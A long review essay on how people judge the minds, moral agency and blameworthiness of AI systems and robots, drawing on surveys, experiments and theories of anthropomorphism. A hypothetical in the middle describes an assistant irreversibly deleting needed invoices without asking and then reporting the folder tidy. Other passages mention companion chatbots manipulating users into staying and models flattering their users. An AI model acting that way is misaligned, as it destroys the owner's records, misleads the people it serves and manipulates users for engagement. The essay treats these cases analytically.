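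According to the HRI Scale Database, the scale meets 11 of 13 guidelines for building a questionnaire, including tests of its reliability and validity. The two it doesn't meet are having at least ten respondents for each statement in the original set and reporting how strongly each statement belonged to its group. The scores do correlate with other attitudes as one would expect. Banks reports in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* that people who saw more moral capacity in a robot also trusted it more and expected more goodwill from it.

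Surprisingly, the dependency group contains statements about autonomy and intention, worded in reverse, so the scale measures agency as a lack of dependence on programmers. This fits how people explain their judgements in their own words. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found that participants often described AI systems as programmed, and therefore as not intending the wrong they did. Participants described human wrongdoers as either fully responsible or mistaken.

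But whether a machine depends on its programming concerns where its behaviour came from, not whether it acts for reasons. A woman whose parents trained her to be honest can still be honest for good reasons. The word "programmed" also fits language models poorly, because developers train them and don't write their answers in advance. Someone who knows this might give a chatbot a low dependency score without thinking it any more capable of doing wrong.

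A newer questionnaire by Trafton, McCurry and colleagues addresses agency directly, with statements such as that the entity "has goals" and "can create new goals" (*Perceived Agency (PA) Scale*, HRI Scale Database, 2024). Someone could agree that a chess program has goals but think that its programmers gave it all of them. The program would then look like an agent on Trafton's questionnaire and a dependent machine on Banks's, so a finding about "agency" from one may not hold for the other.

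Banks's scale also seems to measure partly whether people expect good behaviour, not only whether they see a *capacity* to do right or wrong. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants rated a human assistant or a chatbot on moral and immoral actions, and also filled in Banks's scale. For the chatbot, higher scores on the scale went with higher ratings for moral actions (a correlation of 0.65) and lower ratings for immoral ones (−0.56). The figures for the human assistant were nearly the same. A measure of capacity alone ought to rise with both ratings, since a being that can choose to help can usually choose to harm.

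### A self-driving car and a chimpanzee

Most studies cover only one or two machines, so a middling score is hard to interpret. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* is more useful here because its 26 entities include 12 that aren't AI systems, from a plate to an adult human. The researchers recruited a sample that matched the United States population by age, sex and ethnicity, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Of the 1,108 people who finished the survey, 975 passed all the attention checks. Each participant saw 13 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered two questions about each of four qualities on a scale from 0 to 100.

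| Average rating | Lowest entity | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla, 54.6 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.7 | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |

The AI systems people rated included Jennie, a robotic puppy; Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy; and Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. People rated ChatGPT no higher than a rock for experience and about the same as a cat for moral agency. A Tesla with the company's "Full Self-Driving" system scored highest of the AI systems for moral agency. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from a chimpanzee's but far below those of a corporation and an adult human.

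People gave the car about as much agency as a chicken, not an ape. Cicero was rated highest for agency of the 14 AI systems but scored above only two of them for moral agency. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to how much harm a system could do. Cicero can lie to people, but only in a board game, while the Tesla can kill someone. The three systems ranked after the Tesla included Replika, a companion chatbot, and Wysa, a mental health chatbot, both of which could badly hurt a vulnerable user.

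Perceived mind was still weakly related to judgements of moral agency. Among the AI systems, a 10-point higher score for agency was associated with about 2.8 more points of moral agency, and a 10-point higher score for experience with 2.6 more. Together, the two scores accounted for only 11% of the variation in moral agency.

Some of this may come from how people read the two questions. The first was how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and the second was how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. People gave the plate an average of 9.3 for moral agency, though presumably few of them think a plate can do wrong. Respondents could take the first question to be about how bad the harm would be, which would give a car a higher score than a vacuum cleaner. When answering the second, they might be thinking of Tesla the company, or of the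 driver, since the description mentions human supervision. After a further analysis, the researchers think such answers are unlikely to explain their results, but they accept that two questions can't fully separate blaming a machine from blaming its makers.

People's answers can also seem inconsistent if taken literally. In experiments, adults said that a robot called Robovie could be in an unfair situation, especially if it seemed to act by itself, but that it couldn't experience unfairness. They may have meant that the treatment broke a rule. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) combines the results of many psychological experiments and finds that people's judgements come close to a "functionalist" view. On this view, we should count some AI systems as moral agents because doing so benefits the people they affect, and any sanctions fall on the humans who are causally accountable.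 If people think roughly this way, those who give the Tesla a high rating are partly demanding that somebody be held accountable for the crash.

### Accidents and intentions

The survey can't show that seeing a mind in a machine *causes* people to judge it differently. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested this by randomly varying the description of a character called Alice. Of the 719 people recruited in Britain, 625 gave valid responses. Each participant read about Alice as either a human or one of four machines. The mach descriptions covered each combination of high or low agency and high or low experience.

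Participants then read nine stories about Alice. In one, she operates an excavator on a building site and digs through a grave she hasn't noticed. In another, she sets salaries at a financial company and consistently gives women lower raises. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was. Zhang and colleagues worked out how much weight people gave to harm (*H*) and intention (*I*) when they judged wrongness, with all three ranging from 0 to 1. The last two columns below show what their formulas give for extreme values.

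| Alice | Formula for wrongness | Severe accident (*H* = 1, *I* = 0) | Severe, deliberate harm (*H* = 1, *I* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI* | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| High-agency machine | 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI* | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I* | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Whether a human Alice meant to do harm changes people's judgment of her by about 0.6. For a low-agency machine, intention changes the judgment by only 0.22, because people judge the machine largely by the damage. In Strawson's terms, "she didn't know" works as an excuse for a person but much less well for a low-agency machine. People judged the high-agency machine more as they judged a human. Averaged over all levels of harm and intention, the formula for a machine differed from the formula for a human by about 0.07 for low-agency machines and 0.03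 for high-agency ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that describing the machine as able to feel had no consistent effect. This seems to conflict with the survey of 26 entities, where experience predicted the moral agency of AI systems almost as well as agency did. But the survey found only a correlation, which could arise if some people rate machines generously in general. Zhang and colleagues changed only the description, so their result is better evidence about causes, though it is limited to nine stories and one country. They suggest that particular feelings such as guilt and remorse might matter even if feeling in general does not. Their check on whether the descriptions had worked also included a question about telling right from wrong, so "agency" again includes some morality.

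As they acknowledge, a company could exploit their results by changing how it describes its product in order to change how the public judges the product's mistakes. According to the formulas, a firm whose machine has caused a severe accident would do better if it had advertised the machine as clever rather than simple.

### Blame and credit

When researchers ask about blame and responsibility rather than wrongness, people usually judge machines more leniently than humans. Zhou (2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents and to other people in matched interactions. A meta-analysis of 146 of them found that people attributed less agency and responsibility to the artificial agents and behaved less helpfully towards them. *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) used 18 scenarios covering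 six areas of morality, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. People blamed artificial agents less than humans in every area, and more often thought the artificial agents had done nothing wrong.

People rarely absolve machines of all blame. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, a human, a corporation or a robot decided to use a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. People blamed the robot, but less than they blamed the human or the corporation. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* finds a similar pattern across 36 studies and describes it as "partial" or "incomplete" moral agency. The phrase fits the averages reasonably well, but an average of 50 out of 100 could mean that everyone holds a robot half responsible, or that half of them hold it fully responsible and the other half not at all.

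People can blame a machine less without holding it to a lower standard. For example, someone can think it quite wrong for a machine to dig up a grave and still hold the site manager responsible. Two experiments with a human-sized robot called Ray led to the stronger claim that machines carry a heavier burden than people to behave well. In the first, 402 people in the United States watched videos of either the robot or a young woman, also called Ray, responding to moral dilemmas. Each participant saw only one Ray, who did either the right thing every time or the wrong thing every time. In the second, 92 people read the dilemmas to Ray face to face. Participants rated how good each response was and how responsible Ray was for it, then rated Ray's mind, morality and trustworthiness.

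People generally thought equally badly of bad responses from the robot and the woman. The main exception was fairness in the face-to-face experiment. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robot's fair response scored 6.3 for goodness and its unfair one 2.1, while the woman's scored 4.9 and 4.4.

The claim about a heavier burden comes from how these ratings were related. Face to face, people's overall view of the woman's morality and trustworthiness was related to both how good her responses were and how responsible she seemed for them. With the robot, the strongest pattern involved goodness but not responsibility, and a weaker one linked trust to good responses for which the robot seemed *less* responsible. On this reading, a robot has to behave well for people to trust it, but people give it little credit for doing so.

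The evidence for this is thin. Only 34 people met the woman, and the analysis related 14 ratings of her responses to six overall ratings of her. It accounted for 99.9% of the variation that the two sets of ratings shared, but with so many ratings from so few people, a fit that good could easily come from chance. The participants also weren't randomly assigned to the robot or the woman, because the robot was too big to keep moving in and out of the room. The fairness ratings are mixed too, since people disapproved more of the robot's unfair response than of the woman's but also approved more of its fair one. It is safer to conclude that people judge the behaviour of both by much the same standards.

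### Meeting the machine

Most of these results come from people who had read a few sentences about a machine or watched a short video. Banks tested whether this matters, again using the robot Ray. In the first of three studies, 422 people read a claim that the robot had or lacked one of four qualities (intelligence, moral agency, the capacity to benefit or suffer, or trustworthiness) and then watched a video of it. All the ratings were higher after a favourable claim, and the effect was much the same whichever quality the claim was about. In a second study, 400 people also watched videos. On the four qualities combined, they gave the robot an average of about 2.8 out of 7 and a woman reciting nearly the same words an average of 5.7.

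Banks then repeated the second study with 42 students who met Ray in person. Their ratings of the robot's mind, morality, capacity for pain and trustworthiness no longer correlated significantly with one another. Several students found the robot unsettling because its air-driven "muscles" hissed and its eyes stared or darted. The woman, who had to imitate the robot's manner, struck people as awkward, and her average fell to 4.1.

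A group this small can easily miss a correlation that exists, and these students were younger and more technically trained than the people in the online studies. The results therefore don't establish that people judge real robots quite differently from robots on a screen. Banks acknowledges the differences between the samples but still warns that studies based on text, photographs and video may mislead. That warning applies to the Tesla's score and to Zhang's stories about Alice.

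Even a short conversation lets people see whether a machine justifies itself, which a description doesn't. Delphi is an AI system trained to answer moral questions. In results published in February 2026, people who questioned it through a humanlike robot or on a website rated its moral competence highly and found it trustworthy. But they marked it down for not giving reasons for its verdicts, and they hesitated to rely on such systems in future. They seem to have wanted the system to justify its answers as well as get them right.

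### Changing beliefs about AI minds

Anthis and colleagues asked the same questions of two nationally representative samples of US adults, 1,232 people in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. People saw significantly more mind in AI systems in 2023 than in 2021, and were more concerned about how others treat these systems. By 2023, one in five believed that some existing AI system was sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. They also felt more threatened, and 69% supported a ban on building sentient AI. The typical respondent expected sentient AI within five years.

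These figures and the survey in which ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock for experience can both be right, because a low average can include a minority who gave high scores. About 10% of people in 2023 thought that ChatGPT in particular was sentient. If one person in ten gave it 50 out of 100 for experience and everyone else gave it 0, its average would be 5, which is close to the score of a plate. That minority may matter more than the average to a company deciding how its chatbot should talk about itself.

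All these numbers will probably also become outdated quickly. The survey of 26 entities described ChatGPT as a chatbot that can "answer questions", and people who see what current agents do may well credit them with more agency. If the pattern in Zhang's experiment holds, they will then judge an agent's accidents less harshly and its apparently deliberate wrongs more harshly. One notorious case could also change how people see other systems, since *The AI Double Standard* found that people judge AI systems in general by the actions of one.

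## Why people start from the human mind, and where this misleads them

People need some idea of what a chatbot is like to rate its mind or judge its mistakes. Few know how one works, and even its engineers can't trace how it produces an answer from billions of numbers. But everyone knows a lot about humans. Psychologists disagree about how people apply that knowledge to machines, and about whether people who do so believe the machines are like humans.

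### Starting from a person and adjusting

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) explain anthropomorphism by where people start. People who meet a robot start from what they know about humans, because this knowledge is rich and comes to mind first. They then adjust for the differences they notice, if they have the time and information to do so. Someone guessing the rent in an unfamiliar city might do much the same, starting from the rent at home and adjusting for what they know about the other city. People often stop adjusting too soon.

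*Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on how children interact with voice assistants, divides knowledge of humans into two kinds. Egocentric knowledge comes from being oneself, as when a user expects a chatbot to resent a repeated question because they would resent it themselves. Homocentric knowledge comes from experience of other people, as when a user expects a chatbot to take notes because human assistants do.

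In this theory, three factors affect how human a machine seems. One is how readily it brings people to mind. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a human shape, a voice and gestures can make people anthropomorphise a robot more. As the title suggests, design and inference are separate steps. For example, a company gives a robot eyes, and the user then concludes that it is watching.

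Another factor is the need to understand and predict things, which psychologists call effectance motivation. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces the idea to Robert White's 1959 work. If the theory is right, people will anthropomorphise a machine more when uncertainty about it makes them anxious, or when a lot depends on predicting it. But the same need could have the opposite effect over time, since someone whose job depends on a machine has a strong reason to learn how it differs from a human colleague.

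The last factor is the need for company. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Users with smaller social networks offline were more likely to say they used it mainly for companionship. This fits the theory, but it is evidence about why people talk to chatbots. Someone can enjoy a chatbot's company without thinking it has much of a mind.

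Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports that brain imaging showed activity in the parts of the brain people use to work out what others are thinking when they considered certain objects. Epley concludes that seeing a mind in a machine may be more than a figure of speech. That may be right, but the same brain activity could occur when someone only imagines a mind, as a reader does with a character in a novel.

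### Predicting a machine by assuming it is rational

Thinking of a machine as a person would be a bad habit if it led to bad predictions. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, argues that something close to it can lead to good ones, whatever is inside the machine. He imagines playing against a chess computer and describes three ways to predict its next move:

- from the *physical stance*, by tracing the electricity through its circuits;
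- from the *design stance*, by following its program and assuming that nothing breaks;
- from the *intentional stance*, by assuming that it has certain goals and information and will do whatever is most reasonable given both.

Tracing a chess computer's circuits would predict its moves in principle but take far too long. By 1971 the best chess computers were also too complex for their designers to predict from the program. A player's best hope was to work out the strongest move and expect the computer to make it. Dennett thinks it makes no difference whether we call what the computer has "beliefs" or an "information store", because we will predict the same move. The same person can also switch stances, taking the intentional stance during the game and the physical stance when the machine needs repairing.

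Dennett expects the intentional stance to work when we have reason to think that something is well designed for its goals, and when the other stances are impractical. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett also wanted it to pick out something that a description of the mechanism would miss. One can say that a thermostat closed a switch because it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees and thought this would warm it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different signals. "It's looking for food" picks out something these activities share, which a description of the animal's nerves and muscles probably wouldn't reveal. By this standard, it is often worth saying that an AI agent is "trying to get a refund", because it may fill in a form, send an email and look for another form, actions that have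 little in common except the goal.

The intentional stance requires far fewer assumptions than the full human model. Dennett imagines visiting a planet whose inhabitants are nothing like us. We could still predict what they do by assuming that they take in information and act sensibly to meet their needs. He calls this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because we wouldn't have to suppose that they share our feelings, hopes or weaknesses. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a person usually makes further assumptions that Dennett's argument doesn't justify, for example that it remembers yesterday, gets bored, or worries about losing its job.

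He also admits that predictions from the intentional stance are "very precarious". They fail if we are wrong about the system's goals or what it knows, if no single action is clearly best, or if the design has a flaw. All of these can happen with an AI assistant.

### An ambiguous instruction

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop tells an AI assistant to "clear out the old invoices". The folder holds 600 invoices, 60 from each of the past ten years. The owner wants a tidier folder but has to keep the last six years' invoices for the tax office.

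The owner starts by imagining a new employee. An employee would realise that "clear out" could mean deleting the files or storing them somewhere else, and would know that businesses have to keep records. They would be nervous about destroying anything, and would remember the fuss in March when the shop lost a warranty claim over a missing invoice. So the owner expects the assistant to ask what "old" means, or at worst to move too many files into storage.

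We can predict better by asking Dennett's question about this particular assistant and working out what it would be reasonable for it to do given its goals, limits and information. Its developers trained it on tasks in which finishing the job earned a high score. The company that sells it has instructed it not to interrupt customers during routine work. It can delete files but can't move them. It has no access to the March conversation, which took place in a separate chat. It will therefore probably choose its own cut-off date. If it keeps only this year's invoices, it will delete 540, including 300 that the owner needs, and then report that the folder is tidy.

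If the company had instructed the assistant to ask before deleting anything, it would ask, as the employee would. The owner's prediction would then be right, but for the wrong reason, and the owner might rely on the assistant's caution where no such instruction applied.

When a prediction about a person fails, Dennett says, we usually suppose first that they hadn't heard or didn't know something, and question their rationality only later. This order is sensible for people, but it could mislead the shop owner. If the owner later asks how long a business must keep its invoices, the assistant may well answer correctly. An employee who knew the rule and deleted the invoices anyway would seem careless or malicious. In the assistant's case, the same behavior may only mean that the rule didn't influence what it did while it was deleting files. Dennett makes a similar point about a man who owns an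 encyclopedia in a language he can't read. The man has the information in a sense, but not in the sense that helps us predict what he'll do.

A safer instruction would be "List the invoices dated before 2021 and delete nothing." A good employee might find this a little insulting, but the assistant has no record of March, so the instruction has to include what the employee would remember.

### Social habits without belief

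Epley and colleagues describe people as making an inference, which suggests that they form some belief about the machine. In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that no such belief is needed, because people respond socially to computers and other media automatically, using the rules they use with each other. This approach became known as "computers are social actors".

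*Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes an experiment on gender stereotypes that Nass and two colleagues published in 1997. A computer taught people some facts, and half of the people heard a male voice while the other half heard a female voice. Those who heard the male voice said the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice said the reverse. Probably none of them thought the computer was a man or a woman, but the voice seems to have been enough to trigger a habit of judging people.

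In 2020 Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan proposed a revision of the original theory. People in the 1990s had little experience of talking to machines, so they relied on their habits with other people. Since then, many people have spent years using voice assistants and chatbots, and may have learned habits that apply only to machines. Someone who barks "Timer, ten minutes" at a kitchen speaker is using a command they have learned works, not treating the speaker as a rude person would treat a servant. On this view, experienced users should behave differently from beginners, whereas the original theory gives no particular reason to expect this.

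Records of real conversations give some evidence of how people's habits change, though over minutes rather than years. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, analysed about 295,000 English conversations between people and language models from April to August 2023. From their second message onwards, users wrote more as they would to a person, with shorter and simpler prompts. They also said "please" and "thank you" more often, although "please" soon became less common again. Schneider and colleagues conjecture that people treat the model as a machine at first and switch to something closer to a human model after reading a fluent reply, but they also suggest that people may just be copying the chatbot's style.

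People's behaviour changed within these conversations, but this doesn't show that their idea of the machine changed. People have little reason to thank a chatbot before it has done anything, and a first message is often long because it has to explain the task. They might write to a very good search engine in the same way. The conversations are also from 2023, when most users were new to language models.

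### Playing along with a character

Clark and Fischer think both the automatic-habit theory and theories about attributing human traits miss something odd about how people treat robots. In one of their examples, an armless robot called Smooth offers water to three people in Denmark and says "Cheers!" in English. A woman raises her glass and says "Cheers" back. A moment later, still smiling at the robot, she talks about it to her companions in Danish, which would be very rude if it were a guest. One of the men never speaks to the robot and looks behind it to see what it is carrying.

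If social habits were automatic, the man should have answered too. If the woman thought the robot was somewhat like a person, it is hard to see why she stopped treating it as one a second later. Clark and Fischer propose that people treat a social robot as a *depiction* of somebody, like a puppet or a statue. A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* can say "that's marble", "that's a statue" or "that's David getting ready to fight Goliath" without confusing anyone. A robot is likewise a machine, a depiction and the character it depicts. The woman drank with the character and then commented on the machine.

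Clark and Fischer use this idea to explain some puzzling answers from children. In a 2012 study, 90 children aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with the robot Robovie and then answered questions about it. Sixty per cent said that it had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. At least 49% must therefore have said both, which would be alarming if they thought of Robovie as a person. Clark and Fischer argue that these children meant that the character had feelings and that the machine could be sold.

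Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer make two claims, which need different kinds of support. One is the philosophical claim that robots *are* only depictions of social agents. The other is that people *think of* them as depictions, which psychologists can test. Other critics think more general mental processes explain the same behaviour, or that people treat robots as robots, not as stand-ins for somebody else.

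The depiction theory handles quick changes of attitude better than its rivals do, but it fits AI agents less well. The actor playing Polonius gets up after Hamlet kills him on stage, but when a character called "your assistant" deletes 540 invoices, the shop owner really loses them. The owner can't treat the assistant's actions as part of a story, even if its apology belongs to one. Clark and Fischer leave room for this, because they hold that people also recognise the designers, makers and owners responsible for a robot. A puppet's audience knows that somebody is working the strings, but it may be much less obvious who is responsible for an agent.

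Perhaps people could put social machines in a separate category instead of starting from the human mind, but that category would be nearly empty at first, and most people would probably fill the gaps with what they know about humans until they had learned about particular machines. The feminist design proposal to treat social machines as "others", distinct from both humans and animals, would be easier to follow if people already had such a category, and some may. When researchers asked the children whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% wouldn't commit themselves, though some of them called it something in between. Freire and colleagues also discuss research on "sociomorphing", which means perceiving social abilities in something without taking them to be human ones, as a dog owner does when they notice that the dog wants to play.

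These theories are more compatible than their proponents sometimes imply. The same person could thank a chatbot out of habit, play along with its jokes, and seriously expect it to remember a promise, though only the serious expectation is likely to lead to a practical loss, such as missing invoices.

### Judging the whole machine by one good answer

If a person can explain a difficult proof, they can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. Human abilities tend to go together, so it is reasonable to guess someone's other abilities from one impressive answer. People judge machines the same way. Clark and Fischer cite research by Fischer showing that people expect a robot that produces more complicated sentences to understand more complicated sentences too.

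In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan measured how people generalise about what language models can do. They collected about 19,000 examples, covering 79 kinds of task, of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing whether a model got another one right. These changes were consistent enough for software to predict. But people's expectations didn't always match how the models performed. When mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to use it for.

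A made-up example shows how this seemingly paradoxical result can happen. Suppose a right answer gains the user $1 and a wrong one costs $10. A weak model makes such obvious mistakes that people trust it with only 10 easy questions, and it gets them all right, for a gain of $10. A stronger model impresses people, so they give it 100 questions, and it gets 80 right, for a net loss of $120.

| | Questions people give it | Right | Wrong | Result |
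|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 10 | 0 | +$10 |
| Strong model | 100 | 80 | 20 | −$120 |

If a wrong answer cost only $1, the strong model would be ahead, $60 to $10. Using better models more is usually sensible, but people use them on the wrong questions because an impressive answer makes them expect success where the model still fails.

The problem remains even though the models in that study are now old and current ones make far fewer mistakes of the kind people noticed in 2024. As failures become rarer, people have fewer chances to learn where they occur, and they hand over more important work. A user who has watched an assistant fix a difficult software bug may not think to check whether it has attached the right file to an email.

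### Which human traits mislead people

Freire and colleagues sort 21 concerns about anthropomorphism into five groups: what people believe, what they become attached to, whether they stay in control of their own decisions, whom they hold responsible, and how organisations and governments behave. The list shows how widely the concerns range. The evidence behind it is uneven, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge, because few of the studies varied how human a system seemed and measured the effect.

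Which human traits people ascribe to a machine also matters. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, participants who thought ChatGPT had more knowledge, memory and reasoning ability were more likely to take its advice. Those who thought it had more feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that someone who considers a chatbot very clever and unfeeling may be more at risk from its bad advice than someone who thinks it has rich feelings. A warning that chatbots have no emotions would do little to protect the first person, who already believes this.

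In three experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI assistant that was set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Accurate advice improved people's scores, while faulty advice made them do worse than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also raised their confidence, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave didn't test whether thinking of the assistant as human caused any of this, and people might defer to a faulty calculator just as readily.

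The human model more clearly misleads people when they believe that a chatbot needs them. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from an online forum for users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's feelings and occasionally put its supposed needs ahead of their own. The posts came from people who chose to write about such experiences, so we can't tell from them how common this is. But it is what one would expect from people who applied the rules of friendship to a chatbot without adjusting them.

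A human model of mind can also direct people's attention to the wrong party. In an audit of companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues found chatbots that sent manipulative messages when users said goodbye, to keep them talking. You might reasonably conclude that a friend who begs you not to leave is lonely, but when a chatbot does it, a better guess is that somebody profits from longer conversations, or that nobody checked what the training had rewarded. One of the apps didn't do this, so companies can avoid it.

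### Mistakes about AI agents

When an assistant can act, a mistaken idea of how it works can directly cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) give the example of a programmer who uses an AI agent to write code, in a proposal for a workshop on *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. Programmers keep a file called .gitignore, which lists the files that Git, a tool for recording and sharing changes to code, should ignore, often including files that contain passwords. A programmer may assume that the agent can't read these files either. If it can, it may send the passwords to the outside company that runs the model.

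If anything, the programmer made this mistake by thinking of the agent too much as ordinary software that obeys the project's settings, not by thinking of it as a person. Someone who pictured a human contractor with access to the whole folder might have been more careful, because a contractor could obviously open the file. Telling people to think of agents as programs instead of humans would therefore be a poor remedy, since both models are right about some things and wrong about others.

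Researchers are still working out how to learn what people expect an agent to do. Sanchez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI. Different researchers ask people to describe a system, teach it to somebody else, draw it, or predict what it will do. Brachman and colleagues (2025) studied what users knew, and wanted to know, about a chatbot that could act on their behalf. Petridis and colleagues (2026) compared how people delegate long tasks to humans and to AI. Both of these studies relied on people's own descriptions.

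Descriptions can reveal worries and hopes that a researcher wouldn't have thought to ask about. But someone can say in an interview that an assistant is "just a program" and still expect it to remember what happened in March. Asking them to predict its next action reveals such expectations better. Sanchez and colleagues warn that these methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

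### What a better model contains

A user doesn't need to understand the mathematics of a language model to predict an assistant better. For most purposes, it would help more to know the following:

- **Its instructions.** These include what the user typed and whatever the company told the assistant beforehand, which the user often can't see.
- **Its operator.** Somebody decides which files it can open, makes money from it, and should answer for what it does.
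- **Its memory.** It may keep notes from earlier conversations, or start each one knowing nothing about the user.
- **Its training.** Freire and colleagues cite evidence that training on people's preferences can encourage a model to agree with and flatter its users. An assistant's enthusiasm for a business plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan is good.
- **Known gaps between what it says and what it does.** The reasoning it writes out may not be how it reached its answer, and "I'm 90% sure" may not mean that it is right nine times out of ten.

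The last item is probably the hardest to learn, because people depend heavily on each other's explanations. If an employee says that they backed up the invoices, the owner can usually believe it, since most employees would expect to get into trouble for lying. If the assistant says the same thing, it is safer for the owner to check that the backup exists.

None of this requires giving up the intentional stance. The owner still asks what it would be reasonable for the assistant to do, but no longer assumes it has an employee's goals and knowledge.

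### Whether teaching it helps

According to Sanchez and colleagues, older studies have found that understanding how a system works can improve people's performance, learning and satisfaction, and help them remember what they learn and apply it elsewhere. In a 1984 experiment by David Kieras and Susan Bovair, some people learned how a simple control panel worked before learning to operate it, while others learned only the steps. Those who knew how it worked learned the steps faster, remembered them better and more often found shortcuts.

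A control panel does the same thing every time, but an AI assistant may not. In 2012, Todd Kulesza and colleagues published a study of a music recommender, which is a closer comparison. People quickly learned how the recommender chose songs, and those whose understanding improved most were more likely to get it to play what they wanted. But a bad song does little damage, and users notice it within seconds. An agent may delete a tax record that nobody looks for until it is needed.

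Teaching people how a machine works doesn't necessarily make it seem less human. Freire and colleagues describe research by Van Brummelen and colleagues, in which a course on conversational AI improved students' understanding of several topics. In a related study, students spent a week in workshops where they programmed Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Afterwards they thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it. It seemed about as human to them as before.

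Whether this is a failure depends on what the teaching was for. People can be fond of a car and still know that it needs petrol. Freire and colleagues sensibly recommend judging such measures by the harm they prevent, not by whether they make a system seem less human. A student who knows what Alexa records is better off than one who doesn't, even if the first student feels closer to it.

By the same standard, telling people that they are talking to a machine is of limited use. New York requires companion chatbots to do this at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. The notice may help someone who has been fooled or has begun to forget. But Freire and colleagues note that people can keep responding to a chatbot as if it were human even when they know it isn't. The shop owner knew that the assistant was an AI and still lost the invoices. A notice saying "I can't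 see our earlier conversations, and I can't undo a deletion" would have been more useful.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests other ways to break the illusion. A chatbot could explain itself before a long conversation begins, step out of character now and then, or regularly invite users to change its personality, to remind them that somebody chose it. Changing the wording alone may do less than expected. Cohn and colleagues found that a system calling itself "I" didn't seem more human overall than one calling itself "the system".

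Researchers could test teaching directly by measuring how well people predict what an assistant will do. They could give half of a group of shop owners a ten-minute lesson on the assistant's instructions, operator, memory, training and known gaps, ask all the owners what it would do with 20 ambiguous requests, and then run the requests on copied files. If the owners who took the lesson predicted 15 results correctly and the others only 9, the lesson would have been worth giving, even if both groups still said "please" to the assistant.

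## Judging a social machine's health by its stories

People often make sense of a single machine by imagining a person. To judge whether a social machine in the collective sense is thriving, some researchers have turned to stories. Tarte, De Roure and Willcox proposed this in *Working out the plot* (2014), a short paper for SOCIAM, a British research project on social machines that ran from 2012 to 2018.

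Tarte and colleagues thought that earlier research had concentrated on the machinery of social machines and had hardly asked what was social about them. A list of Wikipedia's software features and user categories doesn't explain why people write articles. The psychologist Jerome Bruner held that people understand human affairs largely through narratives, and Tarte and colleagues concluded that the stories in and around a machine are a good way to study its social life. They use "story" broadly, to include news reports, legal records and medical histories.

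### Stories within a machine and stories about it

Suppose volunteers on a website identify birds from garden recordings. Someone uploads a call that nobody recognises, and members argue about it for a week until one of them identifies a species that nobody had recorded in that country before. This is a story *within* the machine. Its tellers are also its characters, and anyone who reads it can join in. Tarte and colleagues give the more ordinary example of a help thread on a forum.

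If a newspaper then reports the discovery, its article is a story *about* the machine, told from outside to people who mostly aren't members. Some of those readers may sign up and upload their own recordings, which leads to more stories.

Good stories tend to have characters, a setting, a conflict or mystery, a change and a resolution, though few have all of these. In a social machine, the software and the assigned roles are "plotpoints", places that many stories pass through. Tarte and colleagues think that in a thriving machine stories can start anywhere and join up in ways nobody planned. They compare this to a rhizome, an underground stem like ginger that can sprout at any point, and contrast it with a decision tree. The bird site would be more like a decision tree if volunteers could only choose from a menu of 40 species, and the story of the strange call would end when somebody clicked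 "other".

### Three stages and three axes

Tarte and colleagues prefer to describe a social machine as *rising*, *thriving* or *in decline*, rather than as a success or a failure, because it changes over its life. A machine can stagnate while it is rising, and then decline without ever having thrived. These stages let them describe Wikipedia as a remarkable achievement that is also in decline. But they have no stage for a machine that has finished its task. The network that found ten weather balloons in 2009 broke up because it had done its job, and it would be odd to call that ill health.

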